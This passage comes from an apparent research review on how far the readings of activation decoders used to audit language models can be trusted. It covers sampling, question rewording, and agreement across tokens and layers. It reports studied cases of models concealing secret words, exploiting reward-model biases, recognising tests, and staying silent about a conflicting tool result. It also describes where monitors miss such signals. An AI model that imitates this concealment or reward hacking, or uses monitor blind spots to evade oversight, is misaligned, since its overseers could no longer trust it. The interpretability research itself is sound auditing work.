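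A language model also splits the text into claims. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with every split in the biographies they studied. For NLAs, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 divide descriptions from 1,000 documents into claims about the text, predictions of what comes next, and claims it could not check, and then grade the claims about the text. Most claims about a model's hidden reasoning are ones it could not check. Researchers could still count how often these claims recur, but they couldn't use the same grading to test whether the ones that recur more often are more likely to be true.

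Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a check on individual claims that needs only one description. They deleted each claim and measured how much worse the reconstructor rebuilt the activation without it. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were too noisy for this to be more than a weak check.

### Themes and details

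NLA claims about the general subject of a text, such as that it concerns Joseon dynasty records, are more reliable than claims that name a person or quote a line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this by running their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on text similar to pretraining data. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims, judged whether the text supported them, and rated how specific they were. The researchers describe this judge as generally reliable, though it sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

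False claims were usually still related to the text. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the NLA's output named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real set of royal annals that the text didn't mention. Whether broad claims about a model's reasoning are also more reliable than detailed ones remains untested.

Logic alone explains part of the pattern. A text that names King Jungjong also names a king, so the broader claim is at least as likely to be true. Its share of samples is also at least as large, provided that the grouping counts every description that entails it. In the invented example above, the share falls from 1.0 for the dynasty to 0.6 for a king and 0.4 for Jungjong. The unanimous agreement on the dynasty doesn't support the name. If an auditor gave the whole description a confidence of 1.0 because all ten samples had the same theme, the score would be far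 too high for the name, which might be the most important detail.

Grouping too finely can be just as misleading. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a language model gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 in one sample and 1 October 1998 in two others. Their method put the year and the full date in separate groups and reported a probable error, even though the answers were compatible and the original answer was correct. All three samples would count as agreeing if only the year mattered.

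People also find it hard to decide how much extra detail makes an answer different. In *Let Me Clarify* (2026), two coders independently grouped people's interpretations of 50 descriptions of essays. Their groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.24, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more similarity than chance would produce. One difficulty was deciding when an extra detail called for a separate group. But the number of different interpretations the coders found correlated at 0.73 with people's ratings of how open to interpretation the descriptions were. A score based on the number and size of groups may therefore be useful even if coders disagree about which answers belong together.

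Auditors can limit the problem by choosing the level of detail before they see the readings, based on the decision they have to make. One of Bazzani and Mossing's grading prompts has explicit rules for this. Statements that repeat the same meaning or add detail to the same description count as one claim, while claims with different meanings stay separate even if they are compatible.

### A test on activation decoders

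No published study appears to have measured semantic entropy on the readings of an activation decoder. Torrielli and colleagues come closest, citing Kuhn and colleagues' reasoning to justify counting samples, but they count single words instead of grouping sentences. Their public benchmark accepts an answer and a confidence for each sample, so anyone could add semantic entropy to it. The secret-word task would be a poor test of grouping, though, because its answers are single nouns. The near-synonyms "flame" and "fire" would go in separate groups, since "The secret word is flame" doesn't entail "The secret word is fire".

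A better test would use longer answers that researchers can still grade. Bazzani and Mossing's collection of 849 English essays would be suitable, because the writers have nine known first languages and the researchers removed essays that reveal the answer directly. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Record activations from Qwen3-8B as it reads each essay, and ask an oracle 20 times what they indicate about the writer's background.
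2. Split the answers into claims and group them at two levels fixed in advance, such as "an East Asian language" and "Korean".
3. Compute exact-match agreement, the share of the largest group and semantic entropy for the same answers.
4. Grade the claims about language against the known labels, with vague answers in a category of their own.
5. Repeat the procedure without the activations, to detect default answers.

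Comparing the AUROCs at each level would show whether grouping by meaning improves on exact matching, and whether entropy adds anything beyond the share of the largest group. Researchers could run a similar test on an NLA by sampling 20 descriptions per activation and scoring each claim by the share of samples that contain it.

However, the labels describe the writer, not what Qwen3-8B inferred about the writer. If the model mistook a Thai writer for a Chinese one, an accurate reading of its activation would count as wrong. A probe trained on the same activations would show how much information about the writer's language they contain, which would help separate such cases from the decoder's mistakes.

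## Rewording the question

Samples that all answer the same question can agree because of how the question is phrased, however carefully researchers group the samples. To check for this, a researcher can measure question agreement by keeping the activation fixed, asking about the same thing in several ways, and comparing the answers. The researcher can paraphrase the question, ask about the opposite claim, or reorder the options.

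### What resampling misses

Suppose a target model is about to recommend walking or driving, and a researcher wants to know which. The table shows invented replies from two oracles. One extracts no information from the activation, answers "No" by default and picks whichever option comes last. The other reads "walk" from the activation. The brackets show whether each reply counts for or against the claim that the model will recommend walking.

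| Question | Oracle that follows the wording | Oracle that reads the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model say walk? | No (against) | Yes (for) |
| Will the model say something other than walk? | No (for) | No (for) |
| Will the model say walk or drive? | Drive (against) | Walk (for) |
| Will the model say drive or walk? | Walk (for) | Walk (for) |

If both oracles repeat these replies in all 20 samples, every question has an agreement rate of 1, and resampling can't tell the oracles apart. The difference appears only across questions. Let $p_j(c)$ be the share of samples under wording *j* that support claim *c*. The question agreement over *m* wordings is

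$$Q(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j(c)$$

For the claim "walk", *Q* is 0.5 for the oracle that follows the wording and 1 for the one that reads the activation. The score distinguishes the two here because the questions are balanced. If all four questions had been paraphrases of "Will the model say walk?", the habit of saying "No" would have produced perfect agreement against the claim.

### A scoring recipe

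A researcher could compute the score as follows:

1. Write several paraphrases of the question that use different nouns and verbs. If the question is open, leave the expected answer out of it.
2. For a yes-or-no question, add an equal number of versions that ask about the opposite claim. A "No" to one of these supports the original claim.
3. For a question with two options, use both orders equally often.
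4. Divide the samples evenly among the wordings, convert each answer into the claim it supports, and compute *Q*.
5. Repeat every wording with activations from unrelated text, to find out what the oracle says by default.

Four samples for each of five wordings cost no more than 20 samples for one.

Nobody appears to have tested this full procedure on an activation decoder, but studies of ordinary language models have used most of its parts. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses five templates to ask for the same fact. One of its confidence scores is the share of templates that produce the chosen answer, so that score can only be a multiple of 0.2. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) combines four instruction wordings with five decoding settings, which can separate the effect of wording from that of random sampling. One of the four wordings also allows the answer "I don't know",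 so it changes the task as well as the phrasing.

*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) compares ways of weighing a claim against its negation. Offering both as options in one multiple-choice question worked better overall than asking separately whether each was true.

### How much the wording matters

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs into question-answering oracles, simple rewordings of the questions raised or lowered test scores by about 10 percentage points. One of their examples replaces "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an answer, so it is more than a paraphrase. The researchers suspect that their minimal training on one narrow set of questions made the oracles more sensitive to wording.

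A change in the score can also understate how many answers changed. A score rises by 10 points if 10% of answers go from wrong to right, but also if 25% do and another 15% go from right to wrong.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, held the activations fixed and changed only the question. Jo had asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. For 16 of these, Jo gave an oracle the activations from the point where the model stated its recommendation. The task should have been easy, since the answer was in the text at that point. The oracle always chose its most probable token, so random sampling played no part in the differences:

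| Question to the oracle | Correct |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

Majority voting had not fixed the problem with the first question. In an earlier set-up with five votes per reply, at least four of the five votes were "no answer" in 10 of the 16 cases. Jo concludes that a negative result means little unless the same wording has already worked on a case with a known answer.

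The third question makes the task easier by naming the options. An oracle guessing evenly between them would get eight of 16 right, but this oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 clear cases on activations from unrelated prompts. Its 11 answers of "walk" are therefore more than its default would produce. The experiment covers only one model and one question.

A reading can be correct even when the answers to different question formats disagree. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and then questioned those models directly, without an oracle. The models were right more than 80% of the time on open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" but only about 55% of the time, close to chance, on yes-or-no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?" If oracles have the same weakness, a researcher who required the two formats to agree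 would reject many correct open answers. Scoring each format separately would be safer.

### The default "No"

Qwen-based oracles often answer "No" regardless of the question, so accuracy on the sycophancy test in *Building Better Activation Oracles* was 50%, although the AUROC was 0.83.

An oracle choosing between the two words outputs "Yes" when its score for "Yes" is higher than its score for "No". Suppose the "Yes" score minus the "No" score is *d* = *s* + *b*, where *s* is the support from the activation and *b* is a constant bias. If *b* is very negative, *d* is below zero in nearly every case and the oracle nearly always outputs "No". The AUROC doesn't change, because adding the same constant to every *d* leaves the order of the cases the same.

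This may also explain why the researchers found that phrasing affected AUROC much less than accuracy. If a new phrasing shifts every case's score by a similar amount, many answers may change while the ranking of the cases stays almost the same.

Average accuracy can hide such a default, particularly when one answer is correct more often than the other. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also finds a bias in how ordinary language models answer yes-or-no questions. It therefore computes accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "Yes" and those whose answer is "No", and reports the lower figure, so a model that always says "No" scores 0.

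An auditor with a single reading has no other cases to rank it against, but can estimate the lean by asking about the opposite claim. If the lean is the same for both questions and the support only changes sign, then

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{claim}} - d_{\text{opposite}}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{d_{\text{claim}} + d_{\text{opposite}}}{2}$$

For example, suppose *d* is −0.5 for "Is the assistant changing its answer to please the user?" and −2.5 for the opposite. The oracle's output is "No" both times, so counting replies gives a *Q* of 0.5. The internal scores contain more information, giving a lean of −1.5 and a support of 1.0 for the claim that the assistant is trying to please the user. The estimate will be inaccurate if the oracle handles negation poorly, because the lean would then differ between the two questions.

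### Swapping the order of two options

Donnelly and colleagues corrected for the order of the options when they tested an oracle on their model that marks the tests it recognises with a section sign. They asked "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and then reversed the options. They took the difference between the oracle's scores for the two words in each order, and also averaged the two differences to cancel any preference for a position. They did this at three layers, with and without an instruction to answer with one of the two words.

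The best result came from one order, with deployment first, rather than from the average. Its median AUROC of 0.632 covers four sets of prompts with very different results:

| Prompts | AUROC with the oracle's training | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.716 | 0.196 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with cues that suggest a test) | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.562 | 0.431 |
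| Triggers (agent tasks with hints of a test) | 0.517 | 0.512 |

The researchers picked this version because it had the highest median on these same prompts, so its lead over the average may be partly luck. Averaging also helps little if the preference for a position is constant, since a constant shift doesn't change AUROC. It would improve the ranking only if the preference varied between activations or the two orders had partly independent errors.

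Averaging the scores over both option orders matters more when an auditor has to interpret a single reading. Suppose the score for "evaluation" minus the score for "deployment" is −0.4 when "evaluation" is listed first and +1.6 when it is listed second. The oracle picks the last option both times, but the average of +0.6 favours "evaluation".

The two options also need to be mutually exclusive. The trained model still put the section sign in 98.3% of its replies to MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, when a system prompt told it that it was in deployment. The rate fell to 0.1% when the prompt said that this was not an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues point out that an interaction can be both deployment and evaluation, so "evaluation or not" would be a clearer choice for the oracle.

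Changing the order of the options can't detect a bias toward a particular word. Jo's question always put "drive" last, so the default to "drive" could come from the word or from its position. If the oracle is biased toward the word, it will output "drive" in both orders, and question agreement will be high for an answer that doesn't depend on the activation. The comparison with unrelated text in step 5 would detect this bias.

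### Answers copied from the question

On the secret-word task, the oracle copies some wrong answers, such as "secret", from the question and others from the message to the target model. Paraphrasing helps with copying from the question only if the paraphrases don't share the copied word. "What is the secret word?" and "Which word is the secret?" might both produce "secret", but "Name the noun that the model is hiding" doesn't contain that word. Resampling already catches some of these copying errors, because copied answers usually have lower agreement than correct ones.

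An oracle that ignores the question would look consistent across paraphrases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this behaviour on one test in oracles first trained on two or three million examples of reproducing earlier text. Their outputs were attempts to reproduce the tokens before the activation, not answers to the question. Asking about the opposite claim would expose the problem, because the output would stay the same when the correct answer should change.

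These studies varied the wording, but none appears to have tested whether agreement across wordings predicts an oracle's errors. Torrielli and colleagues asked three versions of the secret-word question but counted each as a separate sample. Their 6,000 samples could be regrouped into 2,000 groups of three, each containing all three wordings for the same activations. Researchers could then compare the AUROC of agreement across wordings with that of agreement across ordinary resamples, using the same number of generations for both. This would test only paraphrases, because the task has no opposite claims or paired options.

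### Readings with and without a question

An ordinary NLA avoids the wording problem because nobody asks it a question, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give its readings more evidential weight for that reason. They examined five conversations in which Claude unexpectedly switched language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the right language well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The references to Russian would have been much weaker evidence if the NLA had named languages at random.

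Questions can also prompt invented explanations. When the researchers asked one of their oracles about a request to bypass electronic locks, it gave the unrelated answer that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable.

The case for asking is that a question makes the decoder address the property the auditor cares about, in a form the auditor can check. An NLA may leave that property out. The likelihood ratio shows what each kind of reading is worth. It divides the chance of getting the reading when the model represents the property by the chance of getting it when the model doesn't. The figures below are invented:

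| Reading | Chance if the model represents "Russian" | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLA mentions Russian | 0.20 | 0.002 | 100 |
| NLA doesn't mention Russian | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| Oracle answers "Yes" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Oracle answers "No" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

With these figures, a mention by the NLA is much stronger evidence than a "Yes" from the oracle, but the NLA's silence is much weaker evidence than the oracle's "No". Silence was misleading in one of Anthropic's tests, a scenario that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail. The model's written statements that it suspected a test were more frequent than the NLA readings indicated. Even at tokens next to the written suspicion, the NLA descriptions didn't mention it.

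Asking for more detail may not produce an answer worth checking. The oracles in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* readily made up specifics when pressed for detail. An unprompted reading can also come from somewhere other than the activation. In one of Anthropic's auditing experiments, the NLA sometimes named a fictional Oxford study that had shaped the target's behaviour. The NLA's verbalizer had started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study.

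An auditor can use both methods by taking a hypothesis from an NLA and asking an oracle about it in several wordings, including one that states the opposite. The auditor should choose all the wordings before seeing any answers. Otherwise it would be easy to keep rephrasing until the oracle's answer matched the hypothesis.

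## Comparing neighbouring tokens, layers and injection strengths

Answers to reworded questions all come from the same activations. A researcher can instead keep the prompt fixed, as it always is for an NLA, and vary the input. This can mean reading the activation at a nearby token or another layer, or injecting the same activation at a different strength. Agreement is harder to interpret across tokens and layers than across samples. The target model's state changes as it processes the text, so two readings may differ and both be right.

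### Claims that recur across tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 to test whether recurring claims tend to be true. They ran it on the last ten tokens of each text, took the claims from the description of the final token, and counted how often each claim appeared in the descriptions of the earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, and they now give more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several tokens.

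The test covers only claims about the input text, so it doesn't show that recurring claims about the model's reasoning are more reliable. Some of the effect may come from broad claims, which are more often true than specific ones and easier to repeat. An auditor should therefore compare how often a name recurs with how often other names do, not with how often a claim about the general subject does.

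Each description came from a new activation and a new random sample, so the count reflects both agreement across tokens and agreement across repeated samples. Researchers could separate the two by comparing this count with one from ten descriptions of the final token alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is unclear how much the neighbouring tokens added.

### True claims at a minority of positions

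A true claim can recur across descriptions and still be missing from most of them. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of four open models to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", making twelve target models. They then ran an existing NLA for each original model, without further training, on every token of the fine-tuned models' conversations.

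The three versions of each model received identical user messages, none of which contained the secret words. The researchers could therefore compare descriptions of the same tokens in models with different secrets:

| Original model | Descriptions naming the model's own word | Descriptions naming one of the other two words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
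| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

Text inversion can't explain these results, because the same text led to different words. But a rule that accepted only claims found at a majority of positions would have rejected the secret word in all four cases. The word is distinctive because it rarely appears in the NLA's readings of a model with a different secret.

Selecting claims by recurrence alone may favour less useful ones. At one token of a message asking for the secret word, all three Gemma-3-12B descriptions mentioned a quiz or word puzzle. They differed only in the puzzle's subject, which was the moon, a ship, or snow and ice. An auditor who kept the most frequent claim could be left with only the puzzle format, which is already apparent from the message.

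Running the NLA on the original model as well would help, since claims that recur equally often in both models probably come from the text or the NLA's general tendencies. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) build this comparison into the input by subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's. The NLA then describes the difference, which recovers the secret word for most of their models.

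The location of the useful tokens also varies. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found the most informative ones before the user's message. Bazzani and Mossing tested secret-word versions of Qwen3-8B and found that the word appeared far more often in descriptions of tokens at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. Descriptions of ten consecutive tokens from the middle of a reply could therefore agree and all omit the word.

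### Why ten tokens are not ten independent votes

The model computes neighbouring activations from nearly the same preceding text, and activations at later tokens can include information from earlier ones. The same decoder then reads them all with the same learned knowledge and tendencies, so if it misreads one activation, it is likely to misread the next in the same way.

Neighbours can also lack the same information. Dingeto tried to recover specific details of the input from single activations of Qwen2.5-7B. The success rate, corrected for chance, was about 6% at every position in the text and every layer from 16 to 27. The general subject was much easier to recover, at up to 50% when Dingeto averaged the activations over positions. An NLA reading ten neighbouring tokens might therefore have to guess a name from the same general subject each time, and it could easily make the same guess.

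A standard formula shows how much such overlap matters. Suppose that each of *n* readings is correct with probability *p*, and that the correctness of any two has correlation *r*. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of the share that are correct:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr]$$

For independent readings, *r* is 0 and the bracket equals 1. With a positive correlation, the variance is the same as for a smaller number of independent readings:

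$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

*Hidden Clones* (2026), which applies the formula to votes by related models, credits this effective number of votes to Kish (1965). Ten tokens with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent votes. Adding more tokens barely helps, because, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows, the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*:

| Correlation | Ten tokens count as | Fifty tokens count as | Upper limit |
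|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These correlations are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured how strongly errors correlate across readings of neighbouring tokens. An auditor could estimate this by grading the same type of claim at several positions in many texts and checking how often the errors coincide.

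Errors in repeated estimates from an ordinary language model can be highly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of two estimates from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 estimates were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. The correlation almost disappeared when the researchers measured each estimate against the average for its question, which means the estimates varied almost independently around an average that was itself wrong. Averaging more estimates therefore gives a better measure of what the model tends to answer but doesn't remove the shared error.

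Tokens further apart may have less in common, and tokens from separate conversations probably have even less. A claim that recurs in five conversations with different wording is therefore probably better supported than one that recurs at five adjacent tokens, although the decoder's own biases would still affect all five readings.

### Readings that appear at only one token

Discarding readings that don't recur at neighbouring tokens can also remove true ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions for the token where it gave this answer referred to deception, but those for the tokens before it did not.

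Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point, not that it had been planning to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's internal features supported their view that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, but this doesn't establish that the reference to deception was true. A filter that discarded claims found at only one token would have removed the reference to deception, along with the evidence about when it appeared.

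#### The any-of-50-tokens rule

To measure whether Claude suspects it is being tested, the same researchers choose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, leaving out tool calls, and have a grader read the NLA description of each. They count the transcript as showing awareness if even one description refers to a test, which is almost the opposite of a recurrence rule.

This rule tolerates very few false mentions. If each description has a probability *f* of mentioning a test wrongly, and the errors are independent, the share of transcripts that the rule flags wrongly is

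$$1 - (1-f)^{50}$$

If errors were independent, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts at a false-mention rate of 0.1% per description, and 39% at a rate of 1%. It would flag fewer if errors were correlated, because false mentions would tend to cluster in the same transcripts. In practice, the rule flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The grader's labels matched the researchers' on 97% of 186 descriptions.

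The rule needed only one mention, but it still detected less suspicion than Claude expressed in writing in the blackmail scenario, where an engineer having an affair plans to replace the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is because they read only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long, and the written suspicion was a small part of it.

Suppose the suspicion takes up 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response, and that an NLA would mention it at all 40. A random sample of 50 tokens would miss all 40 about 60% of the time. It would include two or more of them only 9% of the time, so requiring a second mention would discard most of the samples that contain at least one.

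However, sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either. Reading more tokens nearby might not have helped, and the researchers don't settle why. They also call the choice of any one token out of 50 arbitrary. They use the resulting rates to compare evaluations, not as the probability that Claude believes it is in a test.

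#### The cost of looking for repetition

Reading every token would avoid missing a short passage, but NLAs generate up to about 500 tokens of description for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider reading every token impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. To choose tokens with less computation, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a token's description would be relevant based on the token's place in the conversation, such as whether it was in the user's message or the model's reply.

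For the secret-word models, describing only the top 5% of positions revealed the secret at least once in 95.8% as many transcripts as describing every position. When the researchers required three relevant descriptions, the figure fell to 56.8%. These transcripts averaged about 55 to 90 tokens, so 5% was just three to five descriptions, and nearly all of them had to be relevant. On one set of prompt-injection attacks, where someone hides instructions in the text a model processes, the same requirement lowered the figure from 99.5% to 78.5%. An auditor who wants repeated evidence therefore has to read more positions than one looking for a single lead.

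### Layers where the secret is readable

A decoder may read a fact easily at one layer and fail to read it at another. To find where the secret word was readable, Torrielli and colleagues gave their oracles activations from every layer of four target models, with 100 samples per layer. The word was readable over a run of consecutive layers in each model, but the location varied:

| Target model | Number of layers | Readable layers | Most accurate layer |
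|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 9 to 32 | 28 (50% correct) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | about 37 to 58 | 51 (38%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | about 10 to 21 | 13 (33%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 31 to 59 | 40 (56%) |

The oracles were trained on activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% at half depth and 41% at three quarters. These figures are better for comparing layers than for estimating accuracy. Elsewhere, the paper reports 35% for the best of the three training depths on this model, and accuracy is 23% on the full benchmark, which includes many more messages to the target.

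A vote between the three training depths could easily reject a correct answer, because on both Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-2-9B only one of the three lies clearly within the range of layers where the oracle can read the word. If the oracle correctly answers "moon" at that depth but "secret" at the other two, "secret" wins with an agreement rate of two thirds.

The best layer can also differ between secrets held by the same kind of model. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but it named the secrets "snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag" more reliably when they gave it activations from an early layer. All six are among the seven words that Torrielli and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3-8B named most often when reading layer 18. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the differences in difficulty between words.

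Two layers can also yield different claims that are both true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Reward models score a model's replies during training. An NLA trained just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model didn't mention reward models, but often mentioned the individual biases. An auditor who kept only the claims common to both depths could lose the explanation for the model's behaviour.

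Comparing layers makes more sense once the auditor knows which layers the decoder can read for the relevant kind of information, for example from testing it on target models with known secrets. A disagreement between two readable layers is more suspicious than one between a readable layer and an unreadable one. Agreement between two readable layers is still not independent confirmation, since the same decoder reads both and nearby layers can lack the same details. No published study appears to have measured how well agreement between layers predicts an oracle's errors.

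### Giving one decoder many activations

Voting across tokens or layers produces several readings and counts how many agree. A decoder can instead receive all the activations together and write one reading. This lets it use information that no single activation contains, but it doesn't produce an agreement rate, so the auditor still has to resample the reading or reword the question to get one.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles hallucinate less when they receive activations from more positions, and that the relationship is roughly linear. The largest measured benefit is on a question about why Qwen3-8B is about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when given only the final activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. Qwen3-8B scored lower than 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text, and the oracle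 needed about 20 activations to match that score.

Replacing layer 18 with layer 22 raised the oracle's overall benchmark score by 0.025, and using layers 21 to 25 together raised it by 0.05. The researchers also changed the training data and made the injection stronger. A new set of training questions initially increased hallucinations, probably because the oracle made more specific claims that could be false. Its score for avoiding hallucinations later rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, but several changes contributed to this gain, so it can't be attributed only to the extra layers. Stronger injection by itself raised the score from 79% to 85%.

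For NLAs, the evidence that extra input reduces false claims is weaker. Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer activations from 28 layers at one position, and it matched or beat an ordinary NLA on most of their tests. Adding a summary of earlier positions clearly helped on only one test, in which a judge used the descriptions to work out when a book was written. The verbalizer's claims became much more accurate only later, when the researchers rewarded it for making true ones.

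Extra positions can also make text inversion easier. In another experiment, Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive tokens. The longest passage that its descriptions copied from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor that received only those last 12 tokens of text explained 64% of the variation in the activations, while reconstruction from this NLA's descriptions explained about 80%. An NLA that copies more will make fewer false claims about the text, but it won't necessarily describe more of the model's internal state.

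#### Averaging over a passage

Averaging the activations from many positions and having the NLA describe the result takes less compute than describing each activation separately. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread. Averaging a window of 16 activations reduces the secret word's contribution to a sixteenth if only one of them contains it. Information shared by all 16 keeps its full strength, while details specific to each token tend to cancel out.

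Bazzani and Mossing observed both effects. NLAs named the secret word less often as the window grew. In other conversations, Qwen3-8B invented a fact because the task was impossible, and activations throughout the invented passage were about equally likely to produce a description that mentioned the invention. In these conversations, widening the window improved detection until the window extended beyond the passage, and then detection declined.

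An auditor who compares tokens separately can use the same distinction. Recurrence across tokens is a reasonable test for something that should persist, such as the model's inference about which language a user speaks. Some events, such as detecting a wrong result from a tool, might happen at only one moment, so recurrence is a poor test for them.

### Changing the injection strength

An auditor can also keep the same target activation and vary the strength at which it is injected into the oracle. Torrielli and colleagues based this test on earlier evidence that a language model's answer is easier to change when the model is uncertain. They injected each activation at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the normal strength and generated each answer by taking the oracle's most probable token at every step. They used the agreement rate among the five answers as the measure of confidence.

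The scores separated right from wrong readings on three oracles, but not on Gemma-2-9B. The table compares them with five ordinary random samples at normal strength, taken at the sampling temperatures used earlier to compare sample sizes. Each cell gives the ECE followed by the AUROC:

| Oracle | Five injection strengths | Five random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.404 / 0.763 | 0.131 / 0.823 |
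| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.501 / 0.725 | 0.204 / 0.766 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.649 / 0.495 | 0.198 / 0.745 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.469 / 0.682 | 0.110 / 0.824 |

Torrielli and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to the small number of possible scores. Five answers can produce only agreement rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which are too coarse to express most probabilities. Many readings also get the same score, so an auditor has little basis for deciding which to check first.

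However, five random samples have the same five possible scores, and their calibration error is less than half as large on every oracle. The bigger problem is probably that the answers rarely change with the injection strength. If the calibration error is entirely overconfidence, the average agreement rate was about 82% on Qwen3-8B, where only 42% of the readings were correct, and about 86% on Gemma-2-9B, where 21% were correct. When an oracle always takes its most probable token, a moderate change in strength may not change the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

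The most common answer across injection strengths was correct more often than the most common answer among five random samples on all four oracles, because high sampling temperatures scatter the answers. But it was only about as accurate as a single answer at normal strength, so the extra generations mainly added a weak confidence score.

Torrielli and colleagues still consider the method useful as a yes-or-no check of stability. An answer that changes at nearby strengths is suspect, at least on the three oracles where the scores were somewhat informative. Readings from NLAs may call for more caution, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers were sensitive to the scale of the injected activation, which they set to a fixed value before training. A different scale might therefore change the description because the verbalizer had never trained on it. If an oracle's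 answer is stable, the usual way to check whether it is a default answer is to run the oracle at strength 0.

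## When a decoder agrees with itself on a wrong reading

Agreement supports a reading only if the decoder's answers vary when the activation doesn't support them. They mostly do on the secret-word task, so Torrielli and colleagues could use agreement to separate right readings from wrong ones. In other experiments, oracles gave the same answer to different activations or put most of their probability on a wrong word. The researchers rarely sampled one question repeatedly, so the agreement rate in these cases is usually inferred from other data they recorded.

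### The same answer for different activations

Jakkli and colleagues' oracle gave the answers "10" and "12" for every arithmetic problem, whatever the true answer. The target model had its written reasoning switched off and had not yet answered. The oracle gave the same numbers whether it received activations from the whole prompt or only from the formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn.

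High agreement is inferred here, because the researchers report which numbers recurred across problems but not how often the oracle gave the same number when they repeated a question. An oracle that switched evenly between "10" and "12" would have an agreement rate of about 0.5, and one that settled on a single number for each problem would have a rate near 1. Even 0.5 would look like substantial support on a question with thousands of possible answers.

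The researchers also tested whether the oracle could tell two states apart when the words were identical. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one that left something out. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. They then collected 54 neutral phrases from the target's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred with both complete and incomplete problems. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 comparisons. It never identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was.

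How much agreement this implies depends on how the oracle chose its answers. If it sampled them at random, two answers can't match more often than the most probable answer appears, so a match rate of 53 in 54 implies average agreement of at least about 0.98. If it always took the most probable answer, that answer might have had a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so agreement among sampled answers could be low.

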